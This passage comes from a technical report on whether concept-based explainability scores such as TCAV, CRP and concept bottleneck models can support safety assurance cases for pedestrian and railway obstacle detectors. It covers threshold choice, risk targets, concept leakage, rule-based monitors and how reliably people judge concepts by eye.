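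Moving along the "legs" direction raises the logit for every image in both versions of the detector, so both have a TCAV score of 1. The score doesn't measure the size of the effect or the distance to the decision boundary. A detector that misses every person in the test set could therefore pass a threshold of 0.8, or even 0.99.

The opposite can happen too. In version C, the legs unit has an output $a$ that grows with the clarity of the legs, but the network caps its influence:

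$$\text{logit}=-3+5\min(a,1).$$

In 80 of 100 images, the legs are clearly visible and $a$ is 2. The logit is 2, and the detector finds the person. A tiny increase in $a$ does not change the logit, so the sensitivity is 0 and these images do not count as positive. In the other 20 images, the legs are faint and $a$ is 0.5. The logit is −0.5, so the detector misses the person, but the sensitivity is positive. The TCAV score is therefore 0.2.

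Version C relies entirely on legs and detects 80% of the people, but all its positive votes come from the people it misses. Real networks have many units and rarely behave this neatly, but they commonly contain functions that flatten out at high values. So a concept with a strong influence can have a sensitivity near zero wherever it is already clearly present.

### Why a CRP share has no natural cut-off

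CRP relevances are amounts of the logit, so they can be expressed as percentages of it. Suppose the logit for "pedestrian" is 10 and one channel that responds to legs has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1, giving it a relevance of 3, or 30%. If we replace this channel with two identical ones, each with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, the network computes the same output for every image, but each channel's share is only 15%.

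A cut-off of 20% per channel would accept "legs" in the first network and reject it in the second. With ten copies, each share would be 3%. Adding up the shares of the channels that represent legs restores the 30%, but only if the analyst has found all of them. Achtibat and colleagues found a cluster of channels for buttons and keys, which shows that trained networks spread related concepts over several channels. These channels are not exact copies, so the analyst also has to decide which ones belong to the concept.

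The share also depends on what the analyst divides by. In the earlier example, three units contributed 3, 2 and −1 to a "dog" logit of 4, and the first unit stood for "fur". The share of "fur" is 75% of the logit, 60% of the positive contributions, or 50% of the total size of all contributions, ignoring sign. Dividing by the logit becomes useless when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and the proportional rule of LRP becomes unstable for the same reason.

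A minimum share also penalises redundancy, which is a drawback for a safety function. Suppose a detector adds 4 to its logit for each visible part of the body, subtracts a constant 3, and reports a pedestrian if the result is above 0. If it recognises heads, torsos and legs, legs account for a third of the positive contributions for a complete pedestrian. If developers train it to recognise arms and faces too, the share of legs falls to a fifth. Both versions detect a person whose legs alone are visible, with a logit of 1. The second version can recognise a half-hidden pedestrian in more ways, but a cut-off of 30% would reject it. If all relevances are positive, no more than three concepts can have a share of 30% each.

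An analyst can instead compute the shares on images of half-hidden people, where legs may account for nearly all of the positive relevance. These shares are more relevant to the safety requirement, but they also show that the percentage depends on which other body parts are visible.

### Cut-offs that researchers already use

Researchers working with concepts do use cut-offs, mostly to decide whether a concept is present. An early and influential one comes from Network Dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues published in 2017. It compares the regions where a single channel responds strongly with the labelled regions of a concept, and counts the channel as a detector for that concept if their overlap, measured as intersection over union, exceeds 0.04. This bar is very low, since two regions of 100 pixels each need to share only 8 pixels to pass. Network Dissection used the cut-off to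 compare how many detectors different networks contain, and a low bar can be adequate for that purpose.

Schwalbe and Schels's traffic sign classifier would pass or fail this standard for the digit "3" depending on how they trained the concept detector, since the overlap ranged from 0.01 to 0.47.

Aslam and colleagues report the necktie scores only for CAVs whose classifiers were more than 75% accurate, and they give no reason for this value. Some such filter is sensible, because a classifier that cannot recognise neckties yields a meaningless direction, but passing it shows only that the layer encodes the concept.

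The same paper compares layers without choosing a cut-off. It first defines two layers as agreeing on a concept if both scores are above an arbitrary value $\alpha$ or neither is. Because the result depends on $\alpha$, it then averages over all values from 0 to 1. If one layer's score is 0.8 and the other's is 0.6, the layers agree for every $\alpha$ except those between 0.6 and 0.8, so their agreement is 0.8. This average is the paper's agreement measure, and it equals 1 minus the difference between the two scores.

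Averaging over all the cut-offs is a good way to compare layers, but it doesn't help an assessor who has to accept or reject a single score. A score of 0.8 passes every cut-off below 0.8 and fails every cut-off above it. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the average over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 is 0.8 again.

In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) use the data to set cut-offs for concepts in language models. They train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents activations with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they sort the test sentences by activation into two clusters, those that activate the feature and those that don't, so the cut-off adapts to the feature's range. However, an algorithm told to find two clusters will usually find them even when the activations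 have no clear gap.

Le Bail and colleagues measure influence separately, by setting a feature to a constant such as 0 and recording how often the predicted label changes. They report the average over all sentences and the average over only the sentences that activate the feature, and the two can differ widely. If a feature is active in 2% of sentences and removing it changes the label in half of those, the average is 1% over all sentences and 50% over the active ones. With a cut-off of 5%, the feature would count as negligible by the overall average and influential by the average over active sentences. An assessor interested in rare but dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian with only the legs visible, would need the average over only the inputs that activate the feature.

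Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, provide the most systematic evidence on cut-offs for deciding whether a concept is present. They measure how strongly each token of a text or image aligns with a concept vector. Most tokens that belong to a concept are hard to distinguish from the rest. In one set of images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the concept's tokens scored above the level reached by 2% of unrelated tokens. A small group of tokens with very high scores indicated the concept much more reliably. Goldberg and colleagues therefore declare a concept present if at least one token exceeds a high cut-off, which they tune for each concept to maximise the F1 score on labelled validation data.

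On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, this rule reached an F1 score of 0.83 with a Llama model, while the best alternative, asking the model directly, reached 0.69. For most concepts, detection worked best when only the top 5% to 10% of the values for tokens with the concept lay above the cut-off. Using 10% for every concept also beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets.

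These results support using the same rule to set the cut-off for every concept, but not the same activation value. A cut-off at the top 10% corresponds to a different activation for each concept, and the analyst needs labelled examples to find it. Goldberg and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why the best fraction varies between concepts. Maximising F1 is also a choice about how to weigh errors, and an assessor who worries more about missed legs than false alarms might prefer a lower cut-off.

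| Cut-off | Basis | What passing it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap above 0.04 | Convention for comparing networks | A channel responds to the concept's region |
| Classifier accuracy above 75% | No stated reason | The layer encodes the concept |
| Boundary between two clusters | Activations of each feature | A sentence activates the feature |
| Activation with the highest F1 score | Labelled validation data | The concept is present in an input |
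| Significance at 5% | Statistical convention | The mean TCAV score differs from 0.5 |

Only the significance test involves the model's output, and it establishes that an influence is consistent, not that it is sufficient.

### What standards and railway practice require

Older safety standards offer little help. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) write that neither IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, nor the railway standard EN 50126 covers the development and assurance of machine learning models. EN 50716, the 2023 standard for railway software, discusses the challenges of AI only abstractly and in an annex.

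ISO/PAS 8800 is a December 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles. Zeller and Schnitzer report that it describes how to develop an assurance argument over a four-phase life cycle, from choosing an AI approach to verification, but does not specify AI safety requirements that a system must meet. If they are right, it is unlikely to contain a minimum TCAV score, although their summary is only indirect evidence.

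The 2021 proposal for the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of robustness. This requirement gives no number and concerns robustness rather than concepts. None of this evidence covers the final text of the Act or the machine learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), so either may contain a numerical criterion.

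safe.trAIn shows how engineers handled the gap in practice. Its safety case rests on five pillars: development processes, redundancy, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, testing, and monitoring in operation. TCAV and LRP belong to the third, which is meant to show that the system does the right things for the right reasons. Domain experts and perception experts review the system's behaviour together. The engineers also made a start on measuring it. They cut off a saliency map at a chosen value and calculated its overlap with the labelled track. Zeller describes this as a baseline for future work and a way to spark discussion, rather than as a test to pass.

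*Landscape of AI safety concerns* describes the project's method for turning such measurements into pass-or-fail requirements. For example, a track detector's performance must not differ by more than $\epsilon$ between real and synthetic images. The method gives no value for $\epsilon$. A team of safety, AI and domain experts must choose it in advance for each use case, because no single solution fits all of them. Where a decision depends on judgement, such as the choice of model design, the requirement can instead be that at least $n$ independent experts approve it, and $n$ also depends on the application.

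In reporting the project's results, Zeller and Schnitzer include "lack of explainability" among the concerns that available methods can show to be sufficiently mitigated. Yet in a talk from the same year, Zeller lists the lack of guidelines for thresholds as a drawback of TCAV, which he calls the only global method available. These claims are in tension because, without a criterion, it is hard to say when the concern is sufficiently mitigated, even if a project has run an explainability method and documented the result.

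### Arguments for and against a universal threshold

A common threshold would make it harder for developers to choose a limit that suits their results. For example, a developer who has already obtained a score of 0.62 can find reasons why 0.6 is enough. A common threshold would also let assessors compare products and tell developers in advance what score they need. Without one, assessors with little experience of machine learning might have to rely on the developer's experts.

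Supporters of a provisional threshold could add that a convention can be useful without a deep justification. The 5% significance level is arbitrary, but researchers understand what it means. IEC 61508 assigns ranges of failure probability to its safety integrity levels, and engineers apply the same ranges to very different machines. A provisional threshold could also improve with experience. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) expects that no single set of methods and metrics will suit every application, but that proven ones may emerge over time for particular applications and techniques.

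The main objection to a universal threshold is that a TCAV score depends on the layer, the classifier and the example images as well as on the network, whereas a failure probability in IEC 61508 has the same meaning for a valve and a brake. A threshold of 0.7 would accept "necktie" in three of the five DenseNet121 layers with an SVM, and in all five with the difference of averages. A standard could prescribe the layer and the classifier, but "the layer before the last" is not equivalent across architectures.

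The required amount of reliance also varies with the system. A car that detects people only by camera may depend more heavily on recognising legs than a train that also has a laser scanner. For some concepts, a high score indicates a fault. In the retinopathy model that Kim and colleagues examined, a sign of advanced disease had too much influence on the mildest grade, so a minimum score for that sign would have counted the error in the model's favour.

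A published threshold would also be a target for training. Aslam and colleagues suggest using their fast scores to guide a network towards or away from concepts during training. This is a legitimate way to improve a model, but a developer could also train until the score met the threshold without the network detecting any more pedestrians, as the toy detector with a score of 1 shows. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* warns more generally that setting a definitive threshold for every metric of a component could lead to wrong conclusions and false confidence, because the component's effect on the safety of the whole system may be unclear.

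On balance, the case against a universal threshold is stronger. The best argument for one is that it stops developers from moving the limit after seeing their scores, but a project can also prevent this by recording its own threshold and analysis procedure before measuring anything. Common rules for the procedure, such as reporting every layer and checking the CAV against random ones, would preserve much of the comparability between projects. Each project would still have to justify its threshold.

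### Deriving a limit from the risk target

In safety engineering, an established way to justify a number is to start from the risk people are willing to accept. Burton applies this approach to machine learning using ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard that covers hazards caused by the limits of a function rather than by malfunctions. The standard requires quantitative acceptance criteria for each safety goal, and validation targets that engineers can use to argue that the system meets those criteria.

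Burton expresses the acceptance criterion as

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i)}P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)}P(i)}\;\ge\;AC .$$

$P(i)$ is the probability that the input $i$ occurs in operation. $A(i)$ means that the input satisfies the assumptions about where and how people use the system, and $G(i)$ means that the system's output is acceptable. The left-hand side is therefore the probability of an acceptable output under the assumed conditions, and $AC$ is the minimum required. Nobody knows $P$ exactly for an open road or railway line, so engineers count failures on test inputs instead. If $\lambda$ is the measured failure rate, the condition becomes $1-\lambda\ge AC$. This approximation becomes less reliable the more the test inputs differ from those the system will encounter.

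safe.trAIn has such a target. Zeller starts from the principle that the train should be overall as good as a human driver. Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, so the project asks how often the system fails when there is one, and allows a probability of failure of 1%. It treats this as 1 minus recall, the share of real obstacles that the system detects. The system must therefore find at least 99% of them.

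A team can check this target directly by testing 299 independent, representative scenarios. If the system passes them all, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of passing $n$ such scenarios without a miss would be $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 299$.

The limit for a single component depends on the rest of the system, so identical networks in different systems can need different limits. Suppose a camera model misses 4% of people on the track, and independent checks during operation catch three quarters of those misses. The system then misses 1%. Without the checks, the model could miss no more than 1% to achieve the same result. Burton notes that engineers may have no effective check for some missed objects, which makes the demands on the model stricter.

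Burton's scheme also has a place for evidence from inside the model:

$$\big(E_1\ge VT_1\big)\wedge\dots\wedge\big(E_n\ge VT_n\big)\;\Rightarrow_{\text{ind}}\;1-\lambda\ge AC .$$

Each $E_k$ is a measurement and $VT_k$ is its validation target. For example, $E_k$ could be the TCAV score for "legs", and $VT_k$ would then be the acceptance threshold that assessors lack. The arrow stands for an inductive inference rather than a proof. Burton calls the remaining gap a "leap of faith" that the evidence should make as small as possible.

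### The missing relation between score and failure rate

To choose $VT_k$ for a concept score, an assessor has to know how the failure rate changes with the score. Burton requires an argument that the measured property clearly correlates with the remaining safety failures and that the method measures the property accurately. He cautions that methods for inspecting a model's internals may not directly measure properties that lead to errors, though they can increase confidence in other analyses.

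If the relation were known, setting a threshold would be straightforward. Suppose researchers had trained many versions of a pedestrian detector, scored each for "legs" using the same procedure, and counted how many half-hidden people each version missed. With these invented results, the assessor could look for the lowest score that keeps the miss rate below 1%:

| Score for "legs" | Average miss rate | Highest miss rate of any version |
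|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

A cautious assessor would require a score of 1.0, because one version of the detector that scores 0.9 misses 2.5% of the people. On average results alone, 0.9 would be enough, but the assessor has to approve one particular detector, so the spread between versions matters as much as the trend.

The closest evidence comes from Rane and colleagues, who compared the lens's ICON share with the accuracy due to the lens in ten skin-cancer classifiers. They measured a relation between a concept score and performance, but for a different score, an artificial shortcut and a small group of similar networks. An assessor can't use this result to determine what TCAV score for "legs" corresponds to a 1% miss rate.

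A relation of this kind could also be misleading. Versions trained on more data might have higher scores and miss fewer people, even if their reliance on legs had nothing to do with the improvement. Training another version to raise its score would then not make it safer. The relation might also hold for one architecture but not the next, so developers would have to measure it again whenever they changed the design.

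Anyone who can count missed pedestrians to calibrate the score can also count them for the detector under assessment, and that count is more direct evidence of safety. A calibrated score would be most useful where failures are too rare to count. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 people, a team would need about 30,000 representative scenarios without a miss. But calibrating the score at that level would require similarly large tests for many versions of the detector, unless researchers could show that the relation between score and miss rate also holds when misses are rarer than in their tests.

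## What an assurance case can still claim with these scores

Even if an assessor cannot justify a minimum TCAV score for "legs", engineers can still investigate a suspicious score, use scores to compare two versions of a detector, or check whether a score is consistent with other test results. Each use supports a narrower claim than "the detector has adequately learned legs".

### Finding faults

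Suppose "painted stripes" repeatedly gets a high TCAV score for the class "pedestrian". The score is only used to decide what to investigate, so it needs no acceptance threshold. Engineers can remove the stripes from test images and check whether the detector misses more pedestrians. If it does, they change the training data and test again. The assurance case could then claim that the developers searched for reliance on the listed unwanted concepts and corrected every case that tests on altered images confirmed.

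To make this claim, the developers must fix the list before the search, report the concepts that raised no suspicion, have stable scores and check for correlated concepts. The altered images are essential because false alarms can outnumber real faults. The user study by Achtibat and colleagues found 89% correct detections and 27% false alarms. At those rates, an assessor with 10 real faults among 100 suspected concepts would raise about 9 correct alarms and 24 wrong ones.

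The search's main weakness is that it covers only concepts somebody thought of, unless the analyst also uses CRP. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection* extends CRP to object detectors and to networks that label every pixel. Its software finds and locates the concepts a model used, but a person still has to recognise whether any of them are unwanted. The search can therefore support the claim that the developers removed certain faults, but not the claim that no faults remain.

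### Comparing versions

An assurance case for an updated detector could claim that the influence of painted stripes is no more widespread in the new version than in the version already in service, when both are measured the same way.

Scoring both versions in the same way means using the same concept pictures, random images, classifier, layer and test images. Only the CAVs have to be new. Using the same random images can make the comparison more precise by making the two scores positively correlated. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the two are uncorrelated, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.06.

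"No more widespread" also needs a margin, since two scores will rarely be identical. A developer can set it by retraining the old version several times from different starting values and measuring how much its scores vary. The margin reflects ordinary variation between copies of the same design, so nobody has to decide how much reliance on stripes is acceptable in general.

A change in the score may not mean a change in safety. One toy detector with a score of 1 missed everyone, while another with a score of 0.2 found most people. A layer may also do a different job after the architecture changes, even if it keeps its name. Engineers should therefore treat a changed score as a reason to investigate, and base the decision to release the new version on its miss rate.

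### Supporting other evidence

The third claim combines a test result with an explanation for it: "The detector found the required share of half-hidden people, and its concept scores are consistent with it having recognised parts of their bodies."

Schwalbe's doctoral thesis on automotive vision, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), distinguishes three main types of error in neural networks: poor generalisation, lack of robustness and faulty internal logic. Concept analysis mainly addresses faulty logic. It can check whether a layer represents the concepts a task requires and ignores those that should not matter, such as a pedestrian's height. These checks complement performance and robustness tests, as in the template by Schwalbe and Schels.

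A score supports an explanation of how a detector works only if it could have counted against that explanation. Suppose that 90% of detectors that recognise body parts would pass a concept check, but so would 60% of detectors that rely on the surroundings. If an assessor initially considers both explanations equally likely, a pass raises the probability that the detector recognises body parts from 50% to 60%. A failure lowers it to 20%, so in this example a failure is stronger evidence against that explanation than a pass is for it.

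In practice, nobody knows these percentages, so an assurance case cannot state how much confidence the score adds. A long list of favourable scores could also make weak test results look convincing. An assessor can guard against this by removing the concept scores from the argument and checking whether the remaining evidence still supports the safety claim.

### A safety case built on a concept bottleneck

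Developers can make concepts easier to check by building them into the network. In a concept bottleneck model, one network predicts named concepts from the input, and a second predicts the final output from those concepts alone. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu et al., 2024) builds a safety case around such a model. The model classifies traffic signs for a car that asks the driver to take over when it recognises a roadwork sign, so the dangerous error is missing one.

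Their argument starts from the goal that the system satisfies its safety requirements in a defined context. Five sub-goals cover the specification, data, design, performance and operation. They describe what the bottleneck contributes to four of them:

| Sub-goal | Contribution of the bottleneck |
|---|---|
| The specification has no relevant gaps | It describes each sign by its concepts, such as a white background, a red border, a triangular shape and a construction symbol |
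| The design suits the requirements | Engineers can read the predicted concepts and impose rules on them |
| The model performs well enough | Separate requirements apply to the recall of each concept |
| The system handles faults in operation | Impossible combinations of concepts raise an alarm |

An ordinary network would have two requirements for roadwork signs, a minimum recall and a minimum precision. The bottleneck adds a minimum recall for each of the sign's four concepts. Costa de Araujo and colleagues write every minimum as $\theta$ and give no value, so the thresholds still have to be chosen. Choosing them is easier here than for TCAV scores, because "the model misses 2% of construction symbols" has a plain meaning and a TCAV score does not.

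The researchers used a public collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes and defined 43 concepts in five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. The model's first network predicts the concepts, and the software rounds each value to 0 or 1. Its second network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, predicts the class. They trained this model and an ordinary network 50 times each, with different starting values.

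| Measure | Bottleneck | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% |
| Average recall across classes | 95.72% | 98.63% |
| Accuracy of the best run | 98.15% | 99.55% |

The bottleneck's average error rate was almost three times as high, at 2.66% compared with 0.94%. For roadwork signs, its average recall was about 2 percentage points lower. Costa de Araujo and colleagues suggest that better tuning could narrow the gap, but attribute part of it to the rounding.

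To check whether concepts and classes fit together, they compared both with the correct labels for one trained model:

| | All concepts correct | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Class correct | 12,288 | 57 |
| Class wrong | 0 | 285 |

The zero, which they take as a sign that the model is coherent, follows almost automatically from the design. Each class has its own combination of concepts and the second network receives only rounded values, so every correctly described roadwork sign gives it the same input. The second network therefore has to learn little more than a table with 43 rows. The zero is reassuring about that network but does not show how the first one recognises a triangle.

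The design was most useful for explaining failures. The best bottleneck model misclassified only one roadwork sign, labelling it a yield sign. It detected the white background, red border and triangle but not the construction symbol, so engineers know which concept to work on.

Two of the proposed safety measures do not work well for the missed roadwork sign. The first is the Hamming distance, the number of wrong concepts, which Costa de Araujo and colleagues use to indicate how severe a failure is. The missed roadwork sign was the most important error to avoid, but its distance was only 1, compared with 7 for a badly degraded snow warning. The second measure is a set of runtime rules, such as "exactly one shape" and "at most three symbols". These would flag a priority-road sign for which the model detected neither a colour nor a shape. But the missed roadwork sign would pass every rule,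 because white, red border and triangle form a valid combination.

### What a bottleneck costs and leaves unverified

A bottleneck requires labels for every concept and a newly trained model, so it cannot help an assessor who has to evaluate an existing detector. Labelling traffic signs is manageable because all signs of a class have the same design, so the researchers could assign concepts to whole classes with 43 × 43 = 1,849 yes-or-no decisions. Labelling each of the 12,630 test images separately would have taken 543,090. Pedestrians have no standard design, so each image would need its own labels. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that concepts are also much harder to define for pedestrians.

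A drawback of labelling by class is that an image of a roadwork sign gets the label "construction symbol" even if dirt covers the symbol. Training then rewards the network for inferring the symbol from whatever else is visible.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) mentions newer approaches that use language models to label concepts. These labels would need checking, just as concept examples written by a chatbot would.

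#### Information that leaks past the concepts

A bottleneck is meant to ensure that the output depends only on the named concepts. Suppose the value for "triangle" is 0.97 for roadwork signs and 0.93 for yield signs. Both values mean that the sign is a triangle, but the second network could tell the two signs apart by checking whether the value exceeds 0.95. The explanation would still be "triangle", even though the decision would depend on a difference between the values that has nothing to do with whether the sign is a triangle. Researchers call this concept leakage.

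Rounding turns both values into 1 and removes the difference. Costa de Araujo and colleagues therefore round the values to avoid leakage, even though this lowers accuracy. Sinha and Zhang, however, report an earlier finding that rounded concepts leak significantly more than unrounded ones. This cannot be true of a network that is already trained, because rounding can only discard information. If developers train both networks together, the first could learn to encode information about the class in combinations of rounded values. This was less likely in the work of Costa de Araujo and colleagues, who trained the first network on the concept labels alone.

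The 57 images with a correct class but a wrong concept can be explained in more than one way. In one of them, the model reported a red border that did not exist and still recognised the sign. The second network may have chosen the sign with the most similar concepts. It may also have learned that a false red border is typical of that sign, in which case the "border" value partly encodes the class. Sinha and Zhang compare ten architectures and credit only four with measures against leakage. None of the ten has all six properties they look for, which include robustness to small changes and a correct understanding of concepts.

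#### Concepts predicted from the wrong part of the image

A predicted concept can also be correct for the wrong reason. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) covered parts of images and measured how much the predicted concept values changed on a scale from 0 to 1. Covering a bird's tail should change the value for "tail colour", but covering an unrelated body part should not.

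| Model and images | Change after covering the relevant part | Change after covering an unrelated part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Bottleneck without human concept labels, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck, birds | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Standard bottleneck, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck, everyday scenes | 0.024 | 0.008 |

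For birds, the choice of which part to cover made almost no difference. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a covered tail by inferring it from the head or body. The averages include many concepts that are absent from an image and whose values may stay near 0 regardless, so the ratio between the two columns is more informative than the absolute numbers.

Raman and colleagues see promise in newer designs such as the probabilistic bottleneck, which represents each concept by a distribution instead of a single value. Its ratio of 3 to 1 on everyday scenes supports this view, but on birds it relied on the relevant part almost as little as on the unrelated one. This makes it more stable but doesn't show that it uses the tail.

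Another test used simple images of triangles and squares, in which the shape on the left gave no information about the shape on the right. Seven-layer networks recognised every concept correctly, yet deliberate changes outside the relevant shape could shift the concept's predicted value by more than 0.9. Covering the unrelated shape changed the value by only 0.052, compared with 0.500 for the relevant one. The deliberate changes are therefore a worst case and provide little evidence about ordinary camera images.

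A pedestrian detector with a bottleneck could achieve high recall for "legs" on complete pedestrians by inferring the legs from a head, then fail when only the legs are visible. An assessor would also need to measure recall on images that show legs alone, and check that the predicted value falls when something covers the legs. Developers should include both kinds of image in training, because training on more varied combinations of concepts reduced a related error in all three collections Raman and colleagues tested.

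### Checking a detector against logical rules

Engineers who cannot replace a detector can attach concepts to it and check whether its outputs are consistent. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) does this with the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person". A violation suggests that the network encoded a leg but did not detect the pedestrian, which is the failure that a requirement about partly hidden people should prevent.

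They trained small linear models on a layer's activations to mark eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles in the image. For each pixel $p$, the rule is then

$$\text{BodyPart}(p)\rightarrow\text{Person}(p).$$

The arrow means "if, then". Because the network's outputs are graded, Schwalbe and colleagues use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. If $a$ is the truth value of "body part" and $b$ that of "person", one version of the rule has the truth value

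$$1-a+ab .$$

A pixel with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$ gets 0.19, which the monitor converts to an alarm value of 0.81. If the detector reports a person there, with $b=0.95$, the alarm value is only 0.045. The software averages alarm values over small windows to reduce the effect of single pixels, then uses the highest average as the image's alarm value.

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule on two existing detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet. They counted an image as faulty if a detector missed at least half the pixels in a roughly head-sized window within a labelled person. A faulty image received a higher alarm value than a fault-free one in about 70% of comparisons for EfficientDet and 63% for Mask R-CNN, where guessing would give 50%.

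The EfficientDet monitor can also reportedly find at least 98% of faulty images while at least 60% of its alarms are right. This is weak evidence that it can tell faulty images from others, because the reported scores that give most weight to recall are identical for all versions of the monitor and match what an alarm on every image would achieve if nearly 60% of the images were faulty. A stricter setting is more useful because at least 95% of the alarms are right, though the monitor may then find only a tenth of the faulty images.

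The alarm threshold also affected the monitor's performance. The monitor for EfficientDet had an F1 score of 0.52 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 0.75 at the best threshold. Engineers can tune this threshold on labelled images because they can count missed people, which makes it easier to justify than a threshold for a TCAV score.

The rule was also useful without any cut-off. Schwalbe and colleagues looked at the images with the worst consistency and found recurring faults. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people whose visible parts were separated by an obstacle, and EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. These findings suggest what to add to the training data.

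They also compared the detectors by their average consistency with the rule, which was 0.991 for Mask R-CNN and 0.977 for EfficientDet. These averages are close to 1 partly because the rule holds trivially wherever there is no body part. The added models were attached to different layers in the two detectors, and they marked body parts less accurately in EfficientDet. For wrists, the overlap with the labelled regions was 0.119 in Mask R-CNN and 0.069 in EfficientDet. Part of the difference in consistency may therefore come from the added models.

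Schwalbe and colleagues state that poor concept models or biased examples lead to wrong alarms, and that a violated rule does not always mean the detector made an error. Rules can also contain human bias. For example, assumptions about a typical body could weaken protection for people who do not fit them. The concept models also use the detector's own activations, so if a leg leaves no trace in the chosen layer, neither the detector nor the monitor will react to it. An assurance case can therefore cite the monitor as an additional check, but cannot treat its errors as independent of the detector's.

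### What people overlook when they judge concepts by eye

Many of these methods still require a person to look at images and decide whether a concept is appropriate. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested how well people do this in a railway setting. The 33 participants, who had no professional experience, saw photographs of people near tracks and a simulated AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". They then saw five image snippets, presented as what the AI had seen, and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

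Each participant completed 60 trials, which combined six situations, two verdicts and five kinds of snippets. If the photograph showed somebody walking on the tracks, the snippets could match it in these ways:

| Snippets | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise match | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Sensible generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Consistently wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
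| Varying relation to the tracks | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant feature | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between sensible generalisation and the wrong action. Participants noticed when the AI seemed to ignore the tracks, but they did not rate it higher for recognising that anyone on the tracks is in danger, whatever they are doing. In explaining their ratings, they often complained that concepts were too imprecise, but never that they were too precise.

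Whether they agreed with the verdict had an even larger effect. They rated irrelevant snippets 44.3 on average when they agreed that a situation was dangerous, but rated precise snippets only 40.7 when they disagreed. An assessor with the same tendency would be lenient about a bad concept whenever the detector happened to be right, which is when a shortcut is hardest to notice.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, followed this up with 59 participants and a feature that clearly should not matter, the background. If all the snippets show the same background as the photograph, the AI may be relying on it. The instructions warned that too much similarity raises doubts about whether an AI will work in other situations. Participants' ratings of the AI still did not differ significantly between identical backgrounds (55.0) and varied ones (53.6). Only 5 of the 59 clearly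 preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones. When the snippets varied in the person's distance from the tracks, the most important feature, participants rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same.

Neither experiment tested safety assessors or a real AI, and participants rated how well the AI had done its job, not whether it was safe to approve. Professionals might do better. The participants in the study by Achtibat and colleagues did, but a black border is much easier to isolate than a background that recurs across several scenes. Until somebody repeats the experiments with assessors, a project should not rely on an unaided visual impression. Assessors can write down in advance which features should stay the same and which should vary, then count both in the concept images before they learn whether the detector's output was correct.

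### What a report of a concept score should record

A second assessor can check a concept score only if the first has recorded the choices that affect it.

| What to record | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Model version and the exact claim | Someone applies the score to a retrained network, or cites evidence that a layer encodes legs as proof that the detector uses them |
| Layer, the reason for choosing it, and the scores of all other layers tested | The developer reports only the layer with the most convenient result |
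| Concept examples, their source and what else they show | The score for "legs" reflects heads that appear in the same pictures |
| Comparison images and how the analyst drew them | Another choice of images changes the CAV, or overlapping draws pass for independent ones |
| Classifier, its settings and its accuracy on new examples | The CAV has no connection with the concept, or a switch of classifier looks like a change in the network |
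| Test images | A score from complete pedestrians appears to cover half-hidden ones |
| Number of runs | A tiny deviation from 0.5 looks important because the analyst ran the analysis often enough |
| Spread of the scores and share of sensitivities that are exactly zero | One lucky run passes for a stable result, or a concept with no effect seems to have a negative one |
| Cut-off, its reason and the date of the decision | The developer moves the limit after seeing the score |
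| For CRP, the propagation rules, the channels and how somebody named them | Two assessors obtain different relevances from the same network and cannot find out why |

With this record, the second assessor can repeat the analysis on the original pictures to check the calculation. The new mean should differ from the reported one by no more than the recorded spread and number of runs would explain. The assessor can also repeat the analysis on new leg pictures to check whether the result holds beyond the first assessor's examples.
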